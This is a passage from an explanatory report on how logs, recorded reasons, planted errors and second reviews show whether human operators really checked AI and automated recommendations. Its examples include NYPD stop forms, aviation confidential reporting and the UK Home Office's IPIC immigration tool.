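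The researchers also tested accountability on commercial pilots (*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*), in the study where pilots remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that the pilots the researchers had made accountable did not perform significantly differently from the others. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

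That second finding is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The instructions may have had no effect because airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so one more demand from a researcher added little. Doctors and caseworkers are probably in a similar position, so a new duty to justify overrides may improve their checking less than the student experiment suggests. Neither experiment tested whether the people who checked more carefully also gave more accurate reasons.

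### The grounds that New York police gave for stops

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that police may stop someone briefly if they have a reasonable suspicion based on specific facts. New York City officers used to write out their grounds for a stop. In 2003, to settle a lawsuit, the city and the people suing it agreed on a form with tick boxes. They took the main grounds on the form from state and federal court rulings, so each was a reason that courts had accepted in some case. Officers could tick as many boxes as they liked, or tick "Other" and write in the details.

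Fagan and Geller (2015), in *Following the Script*, analysed about 4.56 million of these stops from 2004 to 2012. Officers ticked the box for an area with a high incidence of the suspected offence in 56% of the stops. They sorted precincts into five groups by reported crime rate, and found that officers in the safest group ticked this box almost exactly as often as officers in the most dangerous group. The result was similar for much smaller areas, so pockets of crime in quiet precincts don't seem to explain it.

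Officers also gave more grounds per stop over time. The average rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops with five or more grounds rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Officers cited evasive or furtive behaviour in about 40% of stops in 2004 and over 60% in 2011, while their use of "Other" fell from nearly 30% to just under 20%. Fagan and Geller argue that officers had developed scripts, stock accounts that they shared with colleagues and could fit to almost any stop.

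On a police stop form, "furtive movement" can mean anything from glancing at an officer to reaching for a gun. In 2010 a young man named Alvin Cruz secretly recorded officers who had stopped him. When he asked why, one replied, "Cause you keep looking back at us."

Fagan and Geller then tested whether the grounds officers ticked helped to explain where and when they made stops. They first modelled the number of stops in each precinct and quarter from local crime, population, patrol strength and similar facts, and then added the grounds. In five of the seven models, this improved the fit by .10 or less, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit improved much more for drug stops (from .29 to .52) and trespass stops (from .30 to .57). The improvement for drug stops may mean little, however, because an officer who suspects a drug deal ticks a box for "actions indicative of engaging in drug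 transaction", which restates the suspicion without describing what the officer saw.

#### Other explanations for the pattern

Fear of a legal challenge is only one possible cause of these patterns. Fagan and Geller acknowledge that better training could have led officers to notice and record more circumstances, and that officers may have avoided "Other" because it required writing. The department was also demanding more stops. The yearly total rose from under 100,000 in 2003 to over 685,000 in 2011, and supervisors threatened officers who made too few. Meares (2015) argues that stop-and-frisk was a programme and that courts were wrong to treat each stop as a separate incident. If she is right, the true reason for many stops may have been a sergeant's demand for more of them, which the form had no box to record.

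Another weakness of the high-crime comparison is that the box referred to the type of offence under investigation. A precinct with little crime overall can still have many car thefts, so some officers in safe precincts may have been right to tick the box. Jeffrey Fagan discloses in *The End of Intuition Based High Crime Areas* that he was an expert witness for the people who sued the city over these stops in *Floyd v. City of New York*. His analysis uses data that the police department publishes, so others can check it.

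An officer who only wanted to finish the form quickly would tick one box. The rise in the number of boxes ticked fits better with officers building a case that would satisfy a supervisor or a judge, especially since courts let a high-crime area strengthen other grounds that would be too weak alone. But an extra tick takes only a second, and the study had no comparison group of officers whose forms nobody would review. The study is therefore good evidence that the recorded grounds were a poor guide to individual stops, but weaker evidence that fear of blame was the cause.

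In March 2013 the department ordered officers to also describe their specific grounds in words. An organisation could have the same problem if its lawyers draft the menu of reasons for rejecting AI recommendations. Every rejection would then have an approved ground, including rejections made for other reasons.

### Overriding an AI system to look independent

People can also fear looking bad without having broken any rule. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether this fear affects how people use AI advice. He recruited 220 Americans online to identify 50 blurred images by choosing from 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. After each choice, participants saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if it differed from their own. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and they could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer to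 one randomly chosen image was correct.

All the participants had to join a one- to two-minute video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. The only difference was that half of them also knew the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average participant. The review didn't affect their pay, they had never met the researcher, and they didn't have to speak during the call.

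People who expected the review switched to the AI's answer less often, by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 44% of images. Their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog calculates that they were rejecting AI answers that were right 85% of the time in favor of their own, which were right about 25% of the time. The estimate is rough, because the AI was probably less reliable than usual on images where a person disagreed with it. But these participants clearly rejected good advice and reduced their chance of a bonus to avoid a minute of slight awkwardness with a stranger.

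*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) found almost the same result in a follow-up with 449 freelance workers. They did the same task, and a human resources specialist scored them to help decide who would be invited back at double the pay.

| | Switched to the AI's answer, use private | Switched, use visible | Correct, use private | Correct, use visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video call, 220 people | 44% | 39.5% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
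| Paid job, 449 workers | 30.5% | 26.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the results of workers whose use was private, their accuracy gain from the AI dropped to almost exactly that of the workers whose use was visible.

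Almog described the review in neutral wording, and in the second experiment he told workers that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be if they did the same task again with the same AI. This makes it less likely that people used the AI less because they thought they were supposed to. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference. Workers were also realistic to worry that using the AI would count against them. When Almog later had returning workers score one another, they took off slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

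The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose one quality for him to praise in public feedback on their work. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement was 11.9% when their AI use was private and 25.8% when they expected the feedback to mention it.

Neither experiment asked people to explain individual decisions. If one had, a worker who rejected the AI's "dog" might have written "looks like a bear to me". That may be true, but it leaves out that she would have switched to the AI's answer if nobody had been watching. She might not know this herself, although some participants seem to have noticed: 38 of the 110 who expected the review agreed strongly that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 of the 110 who did not expect it. Adding "I didn't want to look dependent on the AI" to a menu of reasons would hardly help, because anyone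 with that motive has a reason not to select it.

Fear of blame can also make people follow an AI system. Almog cites research by the economist Alex Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations give judges some protection from blame when they make a visible mistake. A doctor may feel safer following the software if she expects a jury to ask why she ignored it. So a reviewer can't correct a log by assuming that people override too often or too rarely. An organisation could measure the effect on its own staff by showing managers the override rates of some randomly chosen operators, keeping other operators' rates private, and comparing how the two groups of operators behave.

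### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has long had a way to get honest accounts from people who fear punishment. After a 1974 airline crash, investigators found that pilots, airlines and officials had not been sharing what they knew about hazards, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American private pilots' association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. Within months it arranged for the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. Nowinski and colleagues found their 75 memory failures among these reports.

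The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA stamps the strip that identifies the sender and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

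The immunity is narrower than pilots sometimes assume. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. It will waive the fine or licence suspension if she meets several conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

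Reports of accidents and crimes have no protection. NASA passes them to the authorities with the sender's name attached and advises people not to send such reports.

The pilot proves to the FAA only that she filed a report. Nobody at the FAA reads it with her name attached, so she gains nothing by making herself look good in it. The same separation would suit AI operators well, because an employer reading an override form sees the reason and the name together and judges the operator by both.

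### Honest error and recklessness

The condition that a violation be inadvertent reflects a principle called just culture, which the psychologist James Reason helped popularise in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An organisation with a just culture doesn't punish honest mistakes, but it does punish recklessness and deliberate harm. European Union aviation law has a version that protects staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but doesn't cover gross negligence or wilful violations.

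To tell honest errors from recklessness, Reason recommends asking whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. A doctor who misreads a dose and overrides the warning has made an honest error. A doctor who dismisses every warning unread may look reckless, but if her hospital's software issues three warnings for every drug ordered and all her colleagues dismiss them too, then by Reason's test the fault probably lies with the software.

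The judgment then depends on what the operator knew at the time, and recorded reasons are weak evidence of that. The rule also gives her a motive to describe a deliberate shortcut as a slip. Sidney Dekker writes in *Just Culture* (2007) that people disagree about where to draw the line, so it matters who draws it. A nurse may trust a panel that includes other nurses but say very little to one made up of hospital lawyers.

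### Objections to confidential reports

Reporting is voluntary, so the collection can't show how often anything happens. AOPA acknowledges that pilots often file to get the waiver. They are therefore more likely to report a violation that somebody else may have noticed than a lapse nobody saw. If operators did the same with AI, they would mostly report overrides that a colleague had already questioned.

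Deleting the names also makes the accounts hard to check. Once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can easily compare the pilot's story with the flight data or ask her another question. Confidentiality gives her less reason to lie than someone facing punishment, but if she misremembers, the error will probably stay in the report.

The most serious objection to confidential reporting is that nobody can use the reports against anyone. If a doctor admits in a confidential report that she accepted an AI system's dose without reading it, the patient's family will never find out, and a hearing could lack the facts it needs to be fair.

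Defenders reply that records used for learning should be separate from those used for discipline. Pilots in the FAA's programme must still make every report that was already required, and the FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005, when Congress made reports to patient safety organisations confidential and kept them out of most lawsuits, but left the patient's chart available to the court. For AI, investigators could still see the event log and the required reason, and the operator could send a franker account to an outside body. The family would probably lose nothing, because a doctor would be unlikely to make an admission that she expected them to read.

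In 2001 Denmark began to require air traffic controllers to report incidents, while protecting them from punishment and keeping the reports confidential. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network. Since reporting also became compulsory, the increase can't all be due to the protection. The increase shows that many incidents had gone unreported, but not whether the new reports were accurate.

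Keeping a second record could also make the official one less accurate. Operators who can be candid in a confidential report may enter the safest stock phrase on the official form, and their employer may stop expecting anything better. A hospital could test this by introducing confidential reports on some wards first and comparing how well the official entries match the charts there and on the other wards. It would also have to decide whether to protect doctors who report cases in which a patient was harmed. If it copied the exclusion for accidents, doctors would lose protection in the cases where they had most to fear, and the hospital would learn mainly from near misses.

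## What a log shows when the operator accepted the output

Confidential reports and override menus mostly cover decisions where something went wrong or the operator disagreed with the system. When an operator accepts an output, the event log often contains only their name, the time and the word "accepted", so a reader can't tell whether they spent ten minutes on the file or clicked without looking.

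An organisation may treat a logged acceptance as evidence that the operator used judgment, because the operator was free to reject the output. Critics respond that operators often accept just because it is the quickest way to reach the next case. The British Home Office and Privacy International have this disagreement about IPIC, an immigration enforcement tool whose users must give a reason for rejecting an output but not for accepting one.

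### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

IPIC applies fixed rules, not machine learning, to immigration records and recommends what staff should do next. It has separate rules for tasks such as preparing removals from the country, tracing people who have absconded, and sharing details with bodies such as the National Health Service, which may then charge people for treatment. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) reconstructs how caseworkers use the tool, mainly from redacted training guides that the Home Office released. For removals, the two responses compare as follows.

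| | To accept | To reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | An item from a menu, with an optional text box |
| Further work | Add the action to the main casework system, according to the Home Office | Update other records so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same action again |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |

Accepting a recommendation is the only response that a caseworker doesn't have to explain. She must pick a reason to reject one or to put a case on hold. The Home Office blacked out every item on the menu of reasons for rejecting except "reason not listed". Since the text box is optional, she can apparently choose that item and reject a recommendation without giving any real reason.

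According to the guides, the Home Office collects the reasons to find faults in the rules and the data. This is an innocent explanation for asking only about rejections, since a rejection may point to a fault and an acceptance gives the designers nothing to fix. But if that is their purpose, the reasons were never meant to show that caseworkers had exercised judgment.

According to the guides, caseworkers should accept only appropriate recommendations, and for several sets of rules they should also check two other Home Office databases. Privacy International found no guidance on what to look for in those databases or how to weigh what they find. This gap is serious when a recommendation could lead to detention, because officials must then consider how soon they can remove the person, the risk to the public and any vulnerability such as mental illness.

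Jeremy Bloom is a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, a firm that represents migrants and supplied evidence for the complaint. In a statement published by Privacy International, he said officials sometimes accept recommendations "without any reasons given". One would expect this from the guides, and the lack of a stated reason doesn't show whether the officials had one.

### The Home Office's account and the regulator's response

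The Home Office gave its side in an earlier freedom of information dispute, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, decided in November 2024. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

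The training guide for digital reporting, in which people on immigration bail report to the authorities online, supports the last point. After accepting a recommendation, the caseworker still has to set the person up to report online. This extra step gives her a chance to reconsider, but it can also be purely clerical. Someone can copy an accepted recommendation into another database without thinking about it again.

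The Commissioner accepted this account, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the guides, not whether caseworkers reviewed cases properly or whether the tool complied with data protection law. The account is also compatible with the complaint, because staff who are free to reject the tool's output and have no target to meet can still accept it by default.

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the data in this way. The ICO had apparently not published a decision by early December 2026. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is testing or using.

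On 25 November 2026, the regulator reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, Helios, which holds border watch lists. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff who spotted wrong information in Helios had no dedicated way to report it. In the first ten days, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it nearly impossible to identify which records needed correcting.

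The reprimand shows why an absence of objections can be misleading, though it is not evidence about how caseworkers use IPIC. Staff who saw errors in Helios could not get them fixed, so anyone who counted successful corrections would have overestimated the quality of the data.

### Fewer rejections, and no reasons for the rest

When rejecting takes more work than accepting, people will probably reject less. The extra work should matter most in doubtful cases. A caseworker who sees that a man has a pending asylum claim, which bars his removal, will hardly mind picking an item from a menu. One who vaguely senses that something is wrong with the file may decide that rejecting isn't worth the trouble.

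Privacy International calls the missing reason box a "design nudge" towards acceptance. Its best evidence is the Home Office's evaluation of an IPIC pilot, which noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. But the rate would also rise if IPIC picked more suitable cases, as its designers intended. To separate the two explanations, the Home Office could randomly assign some caseworkers a version in which accepting and rejecting take equal effort. If they rejected more than other caseworkers did on similar cases, the extra effort of rejecting was reducing rejections. Someone would still have to check whether the additional rejections were right.

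Training guides can add to the pressure to accept. The rules for sharing data with other bodies require managers to alert the team that maintains IPIC if "too many cases have been rejected". A sudden rise in acceptances could equally mean that something had gone wrong.

Asking only about rejections also leaves most decisions unexplained. If caseworkers accepted 900 of 1,000 recommendations (an invented figure), the Home Office would have 100 reasons, all from cases where somebody disagreed with the tool. The tool's designers could learn from them where the rules are too broad, but not which wrong recommendations caseworkers accepted. Even those reasons may be of limited use, since the evaluation found that users picked "not listed" disproportionately often.

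The same gap makes it hard to criticise the caseworkers fairly. Privacy International infers that their review was superficial, partly because the rejections that lawyers found in their clients' files concerned clear-cut obstacles such as a missing travel document. But a caseworker who deliberated for an hour over a difficult case and then accepted the recommendation would have left no record of the deliberation, so these rejections are weak evidence that caseworkers didn't think about the hard cases.

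Requiring a reason for every acceptance would make the effort of accepting closer to that of overriding. It would probably also produce many entries like "Appropriate", as compulsory reasons for drug-warning overrides often have. In the invented example, asking about a random 5% of acceptances, straight after the decision, would give the Home Office 45 explanations. Caseworkers would have time to answer properly, and since they couldn't predict which cases they would be asked about, their answers would be representative of the other acceptances.

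Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, present the same problem at a higher speed. The agent asks permission to run a command, and the user typically approves it with a keystroke and gives no reason. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97 and someone who never reads them approves 100, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two. Users can often also tell the agent to stop asking about a type of command, in which case the log may show a hundred authorised actions when the user saw only the first.

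### What people checked before they agreed

Records of what operators did before accepting an output can distinguish between acceptances that look the same in the log. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The simulation recorded which readings each person opened, and the researchers compared these with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis.

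Participants generally checked the aid's diagnoses too little, but their acceptances looked fine because the aid was usually right. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least, though many others who had also checked too little did not follow it. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who had only been told that it might.

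A system can log opened readings without asking operators to explain their decisions, but the log doesn't show whether they understood what they opened. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people followed a wrong diagnosis after opening all the information that contradicted it. In a log of opened readings, these people would have looked like careful users.

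#### Pilots who agreed with a recommendation for different reasons

Having people think aloud can show more of how they used the information. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots think aloud in a flight simulator while choosing where to land after an emergency or an airport closure. Some had a tool that recommended airports, some had one that only pointed out possible problems such as a wet runway, some had both, and some had neither. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, not from machine learning, but the formula weighed so many criteria that pilots could hardly have worked out why it recommended a particular airport.

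In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real closure that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The tool did not account for traffic. Four other pilots who tried the scenario beforehand raised the traffic problem without prompting.

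A record that a pilot had accepted Hanover would not show whether she had considered the traffic. She might have done so and still preferred Hanover, which was one of three airports that the airline favoured if pilots asked. Someone listening to her think aloud would be more likely to know. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pilots thought more beyond the tool's limits when it continuously showed possible problems than when it only recommended an airport after something had gone wrong.

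Across the scenarios, pilots also arrived at recommended airports in different ways. Some chose an airport themselves and took the recommendation as confirmation. Others looked only at the first airport on the list and checked for reasons to reject it. A few changed the tool's criteria to see whether it would recommend the airport they already preferred. If it did, a simple log would show that the pilot had accepted the recommendation, although she had steered the tool to her own choice. A log that included the changed criteria would show this.

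The researchers note that thinking aloud also has gaps, since pilots may have used some strategies without saying anything that revealed them. Each pilot worked with a researcher present and no second pilot, whereas two pilots in a real cockpit would discuss the decision.

#### Answers before and after the advice

As the EDPS suggests, people can also record an answer before they see the AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) collected such answers from 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

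In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. Many of these trials involved correct advice, so the rates understate the risk when the AI was wrong. In the wrong-advice trials, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

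The comparison suggests that people like the cadets may resist bad advice better than the public, but it doesn't show why. The cadets had military training, a professional interest in the task and more experience with AI. Another difference is that the public took part three years earlier, in 2022.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates how often people distrusted the AI. The researchers counted only switching answers as following the advice, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if they included those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If they did, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice. This would have happened often, because the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft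 correctly. Analyses of such logs should count initial agreement separately.

Even when a log records an operator's first answer, it doesn't show what the operator looked at. A cadet who switched answers may have re-examined the wing shape or deferred to the adviser. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although the researchers had varied the accuracy of the advice at random. Following well-tested advice is usually reasonable, but a cadet can do it without checking the aircraft again.

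### How much a tick box or an opened file reveals

These traces can differ greatly in value. In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000 logged acceptances. In 700, the operator reviewed the output, meaning she compared it with the source file closely enough to have a good chance of noticing a serious error. In the other 300, she didn't.

The form has a box marked "I reviewed this". Operators tick it in 99% of the reviewed cases and 95% of the unreviewed ones. The system also logs whether they opened the source file, which they did in 90% of the reviewed cases and 15% of the unreviewed ones.

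| Trace | Reviewed cases | Unreviewed cases | Probability of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked | 693 | 285 | 693 ÷ 978 = 71% |
| Box not ticked | 7 | 15 | 7 ÷ 22 = 32% |
| File opened | 630 | 45 | 630 ÷ 675 = 93% |
| File not opened | 70 | 255 | 70 ÷ 325 = 22% |

Before looking at either trace, an auditor would put the probability of review at 70%. The tick raises it by only about one percentage point, since nearly everyone ticks the box. An opened file raises it to 93%, because people who skipped the review rarely opened one. The size of each increase depends on how often the trace appears when people did the review compared with when they skipped it. That ratio is 99 to 95 for the tick and six to one for the file.

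The probability that an operator reviewed an output also depends on how common review is. If operators had reviewed only 30% of the outputs, an opened file would raise the probability to 72%. An auditor who quotes the 93% for a team that rarely reviews anything would greatly overstate the probability.

An organisation doesn't start out knowing these rates. To estimate them, it would have to find out which acceptances involved a review by some means other than the log, for instance by observing a sample of operators at work. A missing trace doesn't prove that there was no review, as the 22% of cases in which the file stayed closed but a review took place show. The operator may have had a paper copy, or discussed the file with a colleague who had it open.

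Much of the relevant evidence for IPIC would be outside the tool. If the other Home Office databases log who opens a record, an auditor could match those logs with the acceptances. The auditor would also need to know what the records contained on the day of each acceptance. According to a data protection assessment that Privacy International describes, the Home Office keeps each IPIC recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data held with it. The other databases may keep copies of that data, but staff may have updated them since.

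In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Thokozile Phiri (2026) argues that few organisations could show, six months after an operator accepted an output, what the operator saw and whether the operator could still intervene. Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records and offers no survey to support the claim.

### Minimum times

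The simplest thing a log shows is how long the operator took between opening the case and accepting the output. Marc Brysbaert estimated in *How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* (2019) that adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 600-word AI summary takes two and a half minutes to read. An operator who accepts it after eight seconds has had time to read about 32 words.

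A very short interval before acceptance is good evidence that the operator didn't read the summary on that screen, but not that she didn't review the case. She may have read the file the day before, or reviewed ten cases and then accepted them all in a row. An experienced operator may also recognise a familiar kind of case almost at once. A long interval is even less informative, since the log looks the same whether she was studying the file or answering the phone.

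An organisation could use short response times to choose which acceptances to ask operators about. Enforcing a minimum time, for example by keeping the accept button inactive for thirty seconds, would be less useful. Operators would wait until the button became active, and every acceptance would then take at least thirty seconds, so the organisation could no longer identify the hurried ones from the log.

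### Planted errors

An organisation can deliberately insert mistakes to find out whether operators notice them. Airports do this with luggage screeners. Software adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

For IPIC, a test case could be a recommendation to remove an invented person whose pending asylum claim is recorded in another database. The Home Office would have to create matching records in that database, or a careful caseworker would find nothing and recognise the test. It would also need a reliable way to stop anyone from acting on the recommendation or sharing the invented details with another agency.

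Planted errors test whether the operator understood an output, while traces can only show that she opened it. An organisation should also count how often she rejects sound outputs, because someone who rejects half of all outputs without reading them will still catch about half of the planted errors.

Test results are easy to overinterpret. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. An operator who often catches obvious errors, such as a wrong date of birth, may still miss a misstated medical history in a fluent paragraph written by a language model. And even an operator who catches 80% of errors may not have looked at the output that later caused harm.

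The tests can also change the behaviour they measure. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If an organisation plants errors in 10% of cases and real errors occur in 1%, its operators may miss a smaller share of errors than they would without the tests. That is a reason to keep planting errors, but the measured rate would then overstate how well people performed before the tests began, or how well they perform in a team that has none.

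Staff may see planted errors as a trap. Telling them beforehand that tests occur, but not when, removes some of the deception and probably most of the resentment. Quick feedback also lets them learn from the errors they miss, much as Bahner's participants learned from seeing the aid fail.

### Sampled second reviews

In a second review, another person examines some of the accepted cases. In IPIC's version, the data-sharing rules require a manager to check a sample of accepted and rejected cases. The manager can reverse any of them and then clicks "approve case decisions". According to Privacy International, Home Office managers told inspectors during an earlier inspection that staff sampled 100 cases a month. The Home Office also told the ICO that it checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, but this tests the tool rather than the people using it.

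Second reviews show whether the decisions were right, not whether the operator exercised judgment. If most recommendations are sound, a caseworker who accepts them all unread will still pass most second reviews. Small samples can also miss rare errors. If 1% of acceptances are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors more than a third of the time.

A second reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation and her colleague's acceptance may defer to both, so she should review the file and record her own decision before she sees either. Privacy International found no evidence that the managers who check IPIC decisions have extra information or training, so their agreement may add little.

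Second reviews can also be set up to correct errors in only one direction. The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool recommended whether a person on immigration bail should keep an ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker, but it could not recommend ending the tracking. The training materials suggest that reviewers could send a case back if the caseworker had chosen the handheld tracker, but gave only feedback if the caseworker had kept the tag. During three months of 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, officials ended tracking in 0.9% of reviews. That low figure doesn't show that the other decisions were wrong, but such a one-sided check gives no reason to trust them.

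### Watching the operator

All these methods involve monitoring people at work. Logging that a caseworker opened a file is a modest intrusion, since many organisations already record access to sensitive data. Tracking her gaze or filming her face reveals far more about her, including when she is tired or upset, but wouldn't show what she understood.

An organisation can often learn what it needs through less intrusive monitoring. To find out whether a team checks AI outputs, it can combine the traces of many people and delete the names. It can also restrict gaze tracking to volunteers working on simulated cases. Neither method would identify an individual operator who accepts everything unread. For that, the organisation would need named records, ideally limited to actions that are already part of the work, such as opening files.

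Operators will also adapt to whatever their employer counts. Suppose the organisation in the worked example tells staff that it will use opened files in their appraisals. Operators may then open a file and close it again without reviewing the case. If they do this in 80% of unreviewed cases instead of 15%, an opened file raises the probability of review from 70% to only about 72%, hardly more than the tick box did.

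## How far a recorded reason can support a finding of responsibility

Even when a log can show that an operator opened the file before accepting an output, people may disagree about whether she deserves blame for the harm that followed. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. She must have known what she was doing and what could result, or be at fault for not knowing, and she must have had enough control to act differently. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused acts people commit in ignorance or under force. Courts ask similar questions, though the law sometimes makes an employer or a manufacturer pay without a finding of blame.

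### What a log shows about knowledge and control

Suppose a doctor accepts the dose an AI system recommends, and the dose is too high.

| What blame depends on | What the log may show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What she knew | The text and warnings on her screen, and the results she opened | Whether she understood them, and what anyone had told her about the system's typical errors |
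| The time she had | How fast she decided, and how many cases were waiting | The patient in the corridor, and whether she could have put the decision off |
| Her authority to refuse | Whether her account had a working reject button | Whether a manager had told staff not to use it |
| What refusing would have cost her | Extra forms, or a supervisor's approval | A bad appraisal, or a reputation for slowing everyone down |

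The log records how long a reviewer took on a case but not how long she had. The number of cases she must clear gives a rough idea of the time available. If she must clear 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each on average, and ten minutes on one hard case uses up the time for seven others.

It is harder to tell from a log whether an operator had the authority to override an output. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides would have left logs that showed only agreement. The records of a whole office are more useful. If forty people reject no outputs in a year, either the outputs were excellent or something was stopping the staff from rejecting them, and an investigator can ask the staff which it was.

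A recorded reason is mainly evidence of what the operator knew, and it can be good evidence of that even if it isn't why the operator acted. A doctor who typed "will watch for bleeding" can hardly claim later that she didn't know the drug could cause bleeding. The evidence is much weaker if she picked those words from the top of a menu, because she may not have read them.

Ignorance is sometimes no excuse. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the journal issue that warned against it. If he is to blame, it is partly because he failed to read it. Similarly, if an operator accepts an output unread and says she didn't know it was wrong, we still need to know why she didn't read it. She may have a better excuse for that, such as that her employer allowed 72 seconds for a ten-page file.

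### Whether blame falls on the wrong person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Newspapers reported human error. If the operators had been filling in an override form, they would probably have entered something like "too much water". That would have been a sincere and accurate report of why they acted,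 but their belief about the water was false because the instruments gave misleading readings.

Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Someone who only counted the warnings in the log would miss this and conclude that the crew had plenty of notice.

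Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed.

Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The examples can't show how often blame is misplaced, and one is a counterexample. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, perhaps because investigators had worked on the causes for months before the story broke. The general claim does have some experimental support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had people read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When both made an error, participants blamed the machine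 less than the human.

#### Meaningful human control

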